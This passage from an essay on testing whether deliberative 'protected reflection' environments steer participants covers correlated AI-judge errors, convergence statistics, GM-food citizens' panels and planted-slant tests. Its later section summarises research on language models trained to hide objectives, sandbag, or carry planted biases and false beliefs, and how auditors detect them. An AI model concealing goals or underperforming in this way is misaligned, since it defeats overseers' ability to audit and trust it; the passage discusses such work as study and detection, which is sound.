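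Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Their main panel used five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download): Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model judged under two instructions, which made ten judges. Because the judges had an average correlation of 0.21, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

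The more capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent models. Changing provider made almost no difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 among strong models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a strong model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

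A different kind of system may still make the same mistakes as language models. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on tasks such as grading essays. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, whereas about 50 per cent would be expected if the errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, who tended to give higher grades than the machines did.

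These studies tested how well models judge text and answer questions, so their correlations may not apply to moral advice. But in the earlier experiment by Rahman's team, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people towards personal values. If five teams each chose one of these systems, all five sites might shift their participants the same way.

### How much five agreements are worth

The same formula gives an effective number of environments, which is the number of fully independent environments that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. This number affects how strongly agreement between environments supports the view that a verdict is the participants' own. If the odds of that start even, and each environment is twice as likely to yield the verdict when it is their own as when it is not, then one environment that yields it doubles the odds to 2 to 1. Five independent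 environments that all yield it double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 per cent.

If the sites' errors are as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's models, five sites count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391), or 1.95, independent sites. The odds become 2 to the power 1.95, or about 3.9 to 1, and the probability is only about 79 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other correlations, including the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, and to a trial with twenty sites that all agree.

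| Correlation between sites | Five sites count as | Probability that the verdict is the participants' own | Twenty sites count as | Probability that the verdict is the participants' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 92% | 6.9 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 87% | 4.2 | 95% |
| 0.391 | 2.0 | 79% | 2.4 | 84% |
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 74% | 1.7 | 77% |

At a correlation of 0.391, quadrupling the number of sites raises the probability by only about 5 percentage points, and no number of sites raises it above about 85 per cent. Five sites with a correlation of 0.1 give a higher probability than that. An organiser with money for twenty similar sites might therefore learn more by building five very different ones.

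The Kish formula describes the variance of an average, so using its result to count how often the odds double is only an approximation. Hossain and colleagues warn that their effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, but the approximation works fairly well for Kohli's panel. If the three possible answers are equally common and the models' errors are spread evenly between them, it predicts that a unanimous panel will be right about 92 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 90.9 per cent. By comparison, nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. One success on a language task is limited support for using the approximation on moral verdicts.

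A single average correlation can also hide errors that only some teams share. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. If three of the five teams in a trial belonged to the same school of philosophy, the average correlation across all five could look modest even though their three sites, a majority, shared a serious bias.

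A more basic difficulty is that researchers calculated these correlations against known answers. Kohli could tell when two models were wrong together because human annotators had supplied an answer for each item. Nobody has such answers for what we owe future generations. Measuring how often sites agree doesn't show how often they are wrong together, because sites that faithfully reflect the participants' values will also agree. The 0.391 figure is therefore only an illustration, and the true correlation between environments could be higher or lower.

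The assumption that each site is twice as likely to reach the verdict if the verdict is the participants' own also depends on the designers. If every team could steer its participants to the same figure, the odds that the verdict was the participants' own would stay even, no matter how many sites agreed.

### Making environments more independent

One remedy is to recruit teams that expect different verdicts. Suppose Team B, which thinks the present generation takes about the right amount, builds a site where participants decide to give up 8 per cent of their income. Team B's own preferences probably don't explain that result. If Team A, which thinks the present generation takes too much, gets the same verdict, the agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two teams that think like Team A. Opposed biases could even make the correlation between the sites' errors negative. With a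 correlation of −0.2, two sites would count as 2 / (1 − 0.2), or 2.5, independent sites. But the two teams might still share assumptions, such as that the duty is to people and not to animals.

Organisers could also look for teams from different traditions with different funders. Three teams that depend on the same foundation may all avoid verdicts that would embarrass it. A university, a trade union and a monastery would probably share fewer assumptions than three universities. Even so, a difference that looks large may not make teams more independent. Programmers at opposite ends of the United States made the same mistakes, and models from rival companies were about as closely correlated as models from the same company.

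For this reason, organisers should look for specific shared causes of error instead of relying on general variety. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety. They note that hardware designers try to identify such common failures and change their designs to avoid them. The organisers of a trial could similarly list everything the sites have in common and ask critics how each item might produce the verdict. At least one team could then change each item the critics consider a plausible cause. For example, if every site is residential, one team could let its participants live at home, although this would protect them less from outside influence.

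If the teams use AI, replacing ChatGPT with Claude may do little to make their environments more independent. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that combining strong and small models would lower the correlation more, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with about nine-tenths for the strong ones. A site that used a small model might therefore reach a different verdict because its participants had worse information. A site with no AI would be a clearer comparison, though its designers would also have to write the briefing and scripts without AI, and participants would have less help finding sources and checking arguments. AI would still have some influence, since most participants will have used chatbots before they arrive.

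Finally, the organisers can keep the shared specification short. Every instruction beyond the common question, the final questionnaire and the minimum standards makes the sites easier to compare but more alike. Clarifications can have the same effect. When a student's query exposed a flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to all the programmers, which was sensible for a radar program. But if a team asks whether "future generations" includes animals, an answer sent to every site would spread the organisers' moral view. The organisers could instead let each team decide and record its decision, although the verdicts would then be harder to compare.

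Even very different teams would have some things in common. For instance, all the designers and participants would be alive today and might favour their own generation without noticing. A verdict that reflected this preference could still be the participants' own, but a moral realist would worry that it was wrong, and no selection of present-day teams could settle whether it was.

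## What pattern of agreement would show that a conclusion came from the participants?

Even with carefully chosen teams, organisers cannot judge a trial only by whether its sites agree, because sites can agree for reasons unrelated to the participants. They need to see how the verdict changes when different people attend the same site and when similar people attend different sites.

### Four patterns

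Suppose again that two populations, one strongly concerned about future generations and one weakly concerned, attend Team A's site and Team B's site. At the end, everyone votes on whether people should give up 5 per cent of their income for the future. The invented figures below are the percentages in favour.

| The vote varies with | Team A, strong concern | Team A, weak concern | Team B, strong concern | Team B, weak concern |
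|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Environment only | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 75 | 55 | 50 | 30 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the vote varies with the population but not with the site, the participants are the obvious explanation, since two teams with different aims built the sites. The organisers should still compare these votes with the ones participants would have cast on arrival. If the two populations left at 70 and 40 per cent and had arrived at the same figures, six months of reflection may have done nothing. If they had arrived at 50 and 45 per cent, they probably worked out what their other values implied.

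If the vote changes only when the environment changes, the participants' values made no difference and the conclusion came from the designers, whether or not they intended it.

Most real trials would probably find that both the site and the population matter. In the table, changing the site moves the vote by 25 points and changing the population moves it by 20. People with weak concern at Team A's site were more supportive than people with strong concern at Team B's, so the site mattered more than participants' values. But organisers could easily manipulate this comparison. Recruiting climate campaigners and people who never think about the year 2100 would widen the gap between populations, and hiring two teams that think alike would narrow the gap between sites. Someone independent should therefore choose the populations, and critics should have a say in choosing the teams.

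A vote that varies with neither the site nor the population is the hardest to interpret. It could reflect a moral truth, a slant common to every site, or shared human values that would lead almost anyone to the same answer. The votes on arrival help a little. If support for sacrifice rose from 30 per cent in one population and 40 per cent in the other to 60 per cent in both, a shared slant could explain the change. If support began at 80 and 40 per cent and ended at 60 in both, a slant in favour of sacrifice could not explain the fall in the first population, although pressure to compromise could. Adding populations from very different cultures would make a coincidence of local values less likely, but none of these checks would distinguish shared human values from moral truth.

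### What to settle before the verdicts arrive

Convergence is agreement, within a margin fixed beforehand, between verdicts reached in separate environments. Organisers who choose their criteria afterwards can nearly always find some sense in which the sites agreed. If 51 per cent vote in favour at one site and 49 per cent at another, the sites have opposite majorities but differ by 2 percentage points. If the figures are 55 and 95 per cent, both sites have a majority in favour but differ by 40 points.

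*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) calls the acceptable margin of error a political choice rather than a statistical one, since a small error matters more when opinion is closely divided. It also reports that the median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 participants. If 60 per cent of the public favours a policy, most random samples of that size will contain between 45 and 75 per cent who favour it, so two such groups could differ by 20 points before any discussion.

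The organisers also need to fix the number of environments in advance, or they could keep adding more until enough of them agreed. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is especially easy to get by luck. If a coin toss decided the majority in each environment, five environments would all agree one time in 16, and correlation between the designers' choices would make this more likely.

When organisers assess agreement, they should count the environments in which a conclusion was reached rather than the groups that reached it. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes a Bavarian project on consumer protection in which 425 citizens met in 18 planning cells across five localities. Every cell went through the same sixteen sessions, as the method requires, and the commissioning body and conveners had chosen the topics and speakers. The 18 cells therefore count as one environment, and agreement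 among them would not show whether the programme had influenced their conclusions.

The organisers must also decide what the sites have to agree about. The strictest choice is the verdict itself, such as a share of income. A looser one is the ranking of several options. Suppose participants can choose between giving up nothing, 1, 5 or 10 per cent of income. Team A's participants rank 5 first, then 1, 10 and nothing, while Team B's rank 1 first, then 5, 10 and nothing. They disagree about the best option but agree on five of the six pairs, and both put "nothing" last. But comparing rankings requires a common list because, as Spada and Peixoto point out, groups that write their own options end up ranking different things. Organisers could let participants develop their own proposals and also rank a standard list at the end, but that list would be one more feature that all the sites share.

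Agreement on reasons is the most informative and the hardest to measure. Participants at one site might support 5 per cent because they think the unborn have rights, and participants at another because they want their grandchildren to think well of them. The two groups would probably disagree if the question were about people living 10,000 years from now. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Polarization* that it is hard even to tell which side a speaker is on. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements from online discussions as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neither, and all four agreed on only 15. Deciding whether two statements give the same reason would be harder still. It therefore seems safer to require agreement on verdicts or rankings and to report the reasons separately, as coded by people who do not know which site a statement came from.

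### Testing for agreement

A statistical test that finds no significant difference between two sites does not show that they agree, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose 60 per cent of 200 people vote in favour at one site and 52 per cent of 200 at another. If each vote were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 18 points. The difference is not significant, but the true gap could easily be 15 points. With only 40 people at each site, even 60 per cent against 40 per cent would not be significant, so an organiser who wanted to report agreement could do so by keeping the trial small.

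Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the sites differ by at least the chosen margin unless the results rule this out. With a margin of 10 points, the organisers test whether support at Team A's site could be 10 or more points higher than at Team B's, and separately whether it could be 10 or more points lower. They can claim agreement only if they reject both possibilities. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, this amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10 points.

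For 60 against 52 per cent, that interval runs from about 0 to 16 points, so the trial has shown neither a difference nor agreement. If both sites had results of 60 per cent, the interval would run from −8 to 8 and the sites would pass. A very large trial could find both a significant difference and agreement. With 5,000 independent votes at each site, for example, 60 and 57 per cent would differ significantly, but by clearly less than 10 points.

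In practice, votes at a site would not be independent. Spada and Peixoto recommend treating each mini-public as a single cluster, as medical researchers do when they assign whole villages to a treatment. For a protected setting, each complete run of the site would be one cluster.

Establishing agreement therefore takes many runs. Suppose the results of repeated runs at the same site, with 200 new people each time, have a standard deviation of 5 points, of which random variation in who takes part would alone produce about 3.5. If two sites each run twice, the 90 per cent interval for the gap between them extends about 15 points either way, so they would fail a 10-point test even if their average results were identical. With four runs each, which takes 1,600 people in total, the interval extends about 7 points either way, and the sites pass if their averages are within 3 points of each other.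 A trial with only two runs per site can still reveal a large difference, but its organisers should not expect it to demonstrate agreement.

### The case of genetically modified food

Nobody has applied criteria like these to protected reflection. The nearest real case is a series of mini-publics in which groups of citizens in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland separately discussed genetically modified food. In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009) found that these groups almost always favoured more precaution than governing elites did. Dryzek and colleagues call the elites' outlook "Promethean" because the elites put great trust in technology.

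If sponsors had successfully steered these groups, we would expect the recommendations to follow the sponsors' wishes. In Britain they did not. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) reports that supporters of GM crops in the government launched GM Nation? hoping for an endorsement, but the open meetings and the small groups both called for caution. In Australia, fourteen citizens met for a consensus conference in March 1999, and a representative of Monsanto, the main company promoting the technology, tried to reassure them. The panel reacted with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat and listened to its report from the balcony. The panel recommended caution but did not ask for a ban or moratorium.

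The political settings also differed. Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared GM consensus conferences in Denmark, France and the United States. Denmark actively includes outside groups in policy making and used its conference to integrate citizens' views. The French state is more exclusive and used its conference as a management tool. The United States is open to groups that organise themselves but does little to help them, and its conference served as a means of advocacy. So no single political purpose can explain a cautious result in all these countries.

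The shared format might explain the agreement. Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues chose consensus conferences where they could, which makes the countries easier to compare but leaves the effect of the format unknown. In *Publics at the technology table*, Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001) studied three conferences on food biotechnology held in the same month in Denmark, Canada and Australia, and concluded that the model "travels well". Any bias in the model would then affect the results in every country that used it. But Hendriks notes that participants in a consensus conference write the questions and choose speakers from a list, which leaves the organisers less control than in a planning cell. The British exercise also used other formats and reached a similar result, so the consensus conference format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

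A more serious possibility is that the organisers all recruited people with little to lose from caution. Consensus conferences typically select citizens with no substantial ties to the interest groups involved, much as the small GM Nation? groups did. Someone whose job does not depend on a new crop can recommend delay without losing anything. Governing elites have to answer for economic growth, so they and the panels may disagree more because of their different positions than because the panels are especially wise.

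The way organisers framed the issue may also have contributed. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, argues that European exercises treated agricultural biotechnology as progress and turned deeper conflicts about farming into questions of regulation. Their sponsors had different aims, such as educating the public, countering "extremist" views or gauging attitudes, but Levidow thinks the exercises shared this assumption. Participants who objected to industrial farming altogether might then have been able to express this only by asking for stricter rules. If so, the shared framing could help explain why the recommendations look alike, even though an assumption in favour of the technology might seem likely to push people away from stricter rules.

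The public may also simply have been more cautious. Europeans had just lived through the mad cow disease scandal and had reason to distrust official assurances about food. But some panels drew distinctions that general caution would not explain. Goodin and Dryzek mention a 1992 Danish panel that deplored engineering animals to withstand existing farming conditions but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases.

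The case is good evidence against the idea that mini-publics simply reach the conclusions their sponsors want. It is weaker evidence that the conclusions came from the participants, because the results resemble the pattern in which the verdict stays the same across populations and environments. The agreement is also loose, since "more cautious than the elites" covers both a panel that wants better labels and one that wants a ban, and nobody defined what would count as agreement before the results were known. A trial to separate these explanations would include panels of farmers and plant scientists, and would ask some panels how to make the crops safe and others how best to feed a growing population.

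### Reordering and moving together

Two sites can end up with the same average even if everyone at one site moved in the same direction while some people at the other became supporters and others became sceptics. Goyal and colleagues measured this difference with a rank correlation. For every pair of participants, they checked who was more supportive before deliberation and who was afterwards. The rank correlation is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it. It is 1 if no pair reversed and 0 if half of them did.

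The data came from two online deliberative polls organised with the technology company Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed safety and harassment in virtual spaces, and in 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. Control groups of 6,101 and 1,094 people answered the same surveys without receiving the briefing or joining a discussion. Participants changed places more than the controls did on 97 per cent of the 71 questions in 2022 and 93 per cent of the 44 questions in 2023.

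The result is very consistent, but the effect is small. In 2022, the median rank correlation was 0.296 for the controls and 0.248 for those who deliberated, so about 35 pairs in 100 reversed without deliberation and 38 with it. In 2023, the figures were about 31 and 34. Most of the reordering therefore also happened among people who only took a survey twice, perhaps because they answered carelessly or thought about the questions at home. Without the control groups, readers could easily have credited all of the reordering to deliberation.

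Goyal and colleagues see the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions and did not just drift together. The reordering does count against the idea that deliberation merely pulls everyone towards the middle. In the 2022 poll, participants' opinions became more spread out on 39 per cent of the questions, while the controls' opinions almost always became less spread out.

A rank correlation does not detect a shift that moves everyone equally. If three participants start at 3, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a slanted briefing raises each of them by 2, they finish at 5, 7 and 10. Their order is unchanged, so the correlation is 1, as it would be if nobody had moved. If discussion also reorders some participants, the correlation falls because of that reordering and still does not reflect the slant. A slanted briefing can also change the order itself if it persuades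 only half the participants and moves them past the others.

Organisers should therefore look at both measures. Comparing average verdicts across sites with different designs can reveal a push that affects everyone at one site. Comparing which participants changed their views can show whether people responded to the question in similar ways across sites. If parents became more supportive and people without children less supportive at every site, that would suggest they were drawing on their own lives, although a briefing full of pictures of children could produce the same pattern.

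Goyal and colleagues also studied why opinions changed, using transcripts from 116 groups in a third poll, which was held with American colleges and had 617 participants. Group opinion moved in the direction of members' statements. It rose about 0.8 points more on the ten-point scale in groups whose average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive than in groups whose average statement was neutral. Participants who said nothing on a topic also moved, though somewhat less. The association was stronger when speakers justified their statements better.

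This looks like people responding to reasons, but a language model scored justification by whether a statement contained examples or anecdotes, which participants can take from a one-sided briefing as easily as from a fair one. The briefing could also have changed people's opinions, which then changed their statements.

The same analysis illustrates why a non-significant result does not show that two things are alike. New arguments did not significantly strengthen the link between expressed support and opinion change. The estimate was −0.118, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.7 to about 0.5, close to the 0.47 estimated for well-justified arguments. Goyal and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that novelty has no effect.

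### Whether reflection should converge at all

Under all these criteria, convergence is a good sign. Philosophers disagree about whether good reflection would lead people to the same conclusions, and the answer affects how organisers should interpret a trial in which participants reach different ones.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where these idealized wishes cohere, which requires strong agreement among many people without strong disagreement from others. Coherence is lower when a person's wishes contradict each other ("muddle") or when what the person would end up wanting is unpredictable ("spread"). It also depends on how strongly people feel, so a firm, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity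 might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

The proposal allows for some disagreement. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI is supposed to leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* contrasts pizza toppings, on which nobody expects agreement, with the wish not to be destroyed. If the procedure found no agreement even on that wish, it would probably be badly designed.

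Arbital also warns against redefining the procedure a dozen times until it gives an acceptable answer, because the version that passes is likely to be the first whose flaws are hidden. Organisers of a trial run the same risk if they keep revising their sites until the verdicts match.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful about convergence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that present moral agreement is a poor guide to what reflection would produce. People agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. But as technology allowed people to pursue their ideals, those who value pleasure and those who value satisfied preferences would want increasingly different lives. People also adjust their views to get along with others. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government,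 and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, whatever directions they choose, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. If each step is random, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much reflection doubles the disagreement. A protected environment that runs for years could therefore produce more disagreement than one that runs for a weekend, even if nothing is wrong with its design.

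This picture holds only if nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. Better information might, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that reflection could remove many errors of fact and reasoning, but they doubt that this would be enough to produce agreement. If there are no independent moral facts, people must still decide how to weigh different goods, and even what makes an experience valuable. These are "free parameters", which neither facts nor logic determine.

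The method of reflection also leaves some choices open. Many philosophers recommend seeking reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Giovanni, with his incompatible beliefs about drowning children and expensive suits, might reach one equilibrium if he trusts his intuitions most and another if he prefers simple principles, without making a mistake either way. The method doesn't guarantee that people with different starting points, or different ideas about which belief to give up, will reach the same equilibrium.

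According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people would be more likely to reach the same beliefs if moral realism were true, but the moral truth might seem so strange or demanding that they would avoid learning it or decline to act on it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they regard as a very narrow target. People could disagree about the ideal use of a galaxy and still agree that the present generation should give up something for its descendants. Their argument is a reason to expect more agreement on broad questions than on precise ones.

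Organisers of a long trial could survey participants every month to see whether similar groups at separate sites grew further apart or closer together. Growing gaps, including between repeated runs at the same site, would suggest that views were drifting. Shrinking gaps would suggest that something was pulling the groups together, but that could be a shared bias as easily as good arguments.

### When disagreement is a finding

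Results can converge across sites even when participants disagree with each other. If every site ends with 55 per cent in favour and 45 per cent against, the sites have produced the same finding, that people like these are divided. If people with strong and weak concern for the future disagree by the same amount at every site, the disagreement reflects what they value. A designer who tried to remove it would be replacing the participants' conclusions with a more uniform result.

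When similar people reach different verdicts at different sites, and each site repeats its own result, the disagreement points to the design. Suppose three runs at Team A's site end with 70, 71 and 69 per cent in favour, and three at Team B's end with 50, 51 and 49. Something about the sites must explain the gap. One team may have steered its participants, or it may have explained the facts better. The organisers could swap one feature at a time between the sites, starting with the briefings, and check whether each swap changes the gap.

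A third possibility is that the same site gives 75, 45 and 60 per cent on three runs with similar people. Neither the design nor the values people brought with them can explain such differences. Early accidents, such as who spoke first or which friendships formed, may have led the groups to different conclusions. Each conclusion might still be reasonable for the people who reached it, but nobody could claim that the wider population would reach it too.

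Mixed results can still guide a decision. Yudkowsky suggests that ruling out a narrow set of futures should take less agreement than steering towards one. If participants at every site rank "nothing" last but disagree about whether people should give up 1, 5 or 10 per cent, the public would have reason to accept some duty to future generations and leave the amount open.

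## Can the checks be tested where the right answer is known?

A check can fail without anyone noticing, so organisers who want to rely on one should find out how often it misses real steering. They can deliberately build a bias into an environment and see whether a checker finds it. They can also put factual questions with known answers through the environment, or send in simulated participants whose values the organisers have assigned. Verdicts about future generations cannot be used for this, because nobody knows the correct answers independently of the process.

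### Planted slants

A planted slant is a bias deliberately added to a test environment to see whether checkers detect it. Suppose one team prepares twenty versions of the site on future generations. It secretly biases ten of them towards large sacrifices, perhaps by leaving the best objection out of the briefing or telling the AI assistant to give objections less space. A second team receives all twenty in random order and sorts them into slanted and unslanted, without knowing how many are slanted.

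The builders first have to run short trials with and without each slant to show that it changes verdicts. If it does not, a checker who fails to detect it has missed nothing important. People in these trials should be told beforehand that someone may try to manipulate them, and should get an explanation afterwards, because the persuasive chatbot that Teng's team tested changed moral judgements for at least two weeks. Manipulating 200 people in this way for six months would be unethical, so most planted slants would have to be small or brief.

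Without the ten clean versions, a checker could catch every slant by calling every version slanted. Some of the clean versions should also have odd but harmless features. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably distinguish AI models that hid their abilities from harmless models with strange habits.

The best-known precedent is a 2025 exercise that Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)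 adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

In a protected setting, the designers' working papers are probably the closest equivalent to training data. These include early drafts of the briefing, the readings they rejected and their instructions to the AI assistants. Checkers who see only the finished site may be in the same position as the team that failed. But the exercise used only one model, which was not harmless, so it could not measure false alarms.

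Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the checkers catch ten planted slants out of ten. If they miss a fraction m of slants in the long run, their chance of catching ten in a row is (1 − m)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

Checkers who caught all ten slants in a test could still be missing up to about 26 per cent of slants, at 95 per cent confidence. If they caught nine of the ten, the limit would be about 39 per cent. In the 2025 exercise, three of the four teams succeeded, which would be compatible with a miss rate as high as about 75 per cent even if all four had had the same access.

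| Planted slants, all caught | Highest miss rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

False alarms need to be measured too, and they can matter more than misses. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of slanted sites and wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean ones. If ten sites in a hundred are slanted, the check will flag nine of them along with 18 clean sites, so two-thirds of its flags will be false. A site that passes would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being slanted. Both results depend on how common slanted sites are, which nobody knows in practice.

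These calculations also assume that the planted slants resemble those the checkers will meet later. Sheshadri and colleagues found that detection depends heavily on how a slant is planted. They used four training methods to plant 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in a total of 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51 per cent for the training method whose behaviours were easiest to detect and 22 per cent for the hardest.

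Some tools lowered the investigator's success rate. It fell to 30.9 per cent when the investigator received summaries from another auditing program, partly because the investigator pursued leads from the summaries instead of exploring for itself. A tool that finds good evidence by itself may not help the people who use it, so organisers should test checkers with all their tools and working habits.

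A slant that appears on only one topic is especially hard to find. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (*Distill to Detect*, 2026) trained small language models to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta while behaving normally on everything else. Two auditing programs that did not know the topic found the preference in only 13 to 37 per cent of sessions. A new method, which amplifies the differences between the suspect model and its original version, raised this to between 30 and 100 per cent. An assistant at a protected site could be fair on every subject except whether to discount future welfare. Checkers should question it about that subject at length, and designers should give them the original model for comparison.

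### Why planted slants may be easier to find

A deliberately planted slant can leave traces that an unintended one would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the training had been about. An AI investigator given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only question the models. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to a narrow set of examples, because mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces.

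A planted belief or slant can have a much simpler giveaway. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted false facts in models and found that asking about "surprising beliefs" uncovered them effectively, because the training documents had described the facts as surprising. Someone who deliberately slants a briefing by rewriting two paragraphs may likewise leave a change of style or a missing reference. An unintended slant is more likely to be spread over hundreds of small decisions about what seemed clear or relevant.

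Test builders can plant only slants they recognise. If designers and checkers share an assumption, such as that the duty is owed only to people, nobody will think to plant it or look for it. The checks therefore probably catch a larger share of planted slants than of real steering.

Organisers could make the test more realistic by asking sincere advocates on each side to record their opinion and then build the fairest environment they can. The checkers would guess which side built each environment, and the recorded opinions would serve as the known answers. If the checkers guessed much better than chance, the designers' opinions would be showing in their work, but a trial with participants would still be needed to show whether this affected verdicts.

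### Factual questions

Participants can also answer factual questions before and after discussing them with the same moderators, AI assistants and rules. Organisers should leave some questions undiscussed, because people may improve just by thinking about a question a second time. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people in an audience eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions for a minute each, and everyone answered all eight again. Discussion reduced individual errors by 31 per cent on average. On the questions nobody had discussed, the crowd's average answers improved by less than 3 per cent.

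Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a setup closer to a site with AI assistants. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. When they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A factual control can therefore detect a difference between two-sided and one-sided formats.

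Confusion alone could explain much of this improvement, though. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent, so a debate that only confused people would have raised accuracy from 41 to about 50 per cent. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. The people with a single adviser started at 51 per cent, so confusion would not have raised their accuracy. Organisers could guard against this problem by including questions that most participants get right at first, since confusion would lower accuracy on those.

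Factual questions can also test for steering if the designers are wrong about some of the answers. Suppose the true figure is 20 per cent, the designers have privately written down 40, and participants start at an average of 30. If participants finish at 22, the evidence had more influence than the designers' belief. If they finish at 38, the designers' mistake has probably reached them through the briefing or the assistants. The organisers would have to keep the true figure from the designers until the end.

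If a site passed these tests, that would show that people can use it to correct mistakes, including some that its designers share. This matters for moral questions too, because people who are wrong about the facts can want the wrong things, as Alfred did with his robot puppy. Failure would be more informative than success, because if participants cannot learn a checkable fact at a site, there is little reason to trust their conclusions there about the year 2300.

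Checks that succeed on factual questions may not work on moral ones, because groups seem to discuss the two differently. In *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence* (1987), Kaplan and Miller asked some groups to find a correct answer and others to decide what was moral or appropriate. Looking for a correct answer produced more informational influence, in which people learn from each other's facts and arguments, while deciding what was moral or appropriate produced more normative influence, or pressure to match what others approve of. Preferences shifted most when groups had to decide the second kind of question unanimously. A factual test would therefore reveal little about whether a setting protects people from that pressure.

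The designers' motives also differ between moral and factual questions, since few designers care about facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. It is unclear how far the benefit carries over even between related factual questions. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related subject that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could again be chance.

### Simulated participants

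Organisers can instruct language models to play participants, assign strong concern for the future to one group and weak concern to another, and check whether the verdicts follow those values. With human participants, they would have to recruit people who already hold the relevant values. Organisers can also erase a simulated participant's memory and give it the reading list in the opposite order, which is impossible with a person.

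Reruns also cost little, so a tester could try far more combinations of design choices than in a trial with people. For example, Hong and Yoon ran 576 simulated discussions of a philosophical novel in *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), varying the chapter, the language model and the assigned values.

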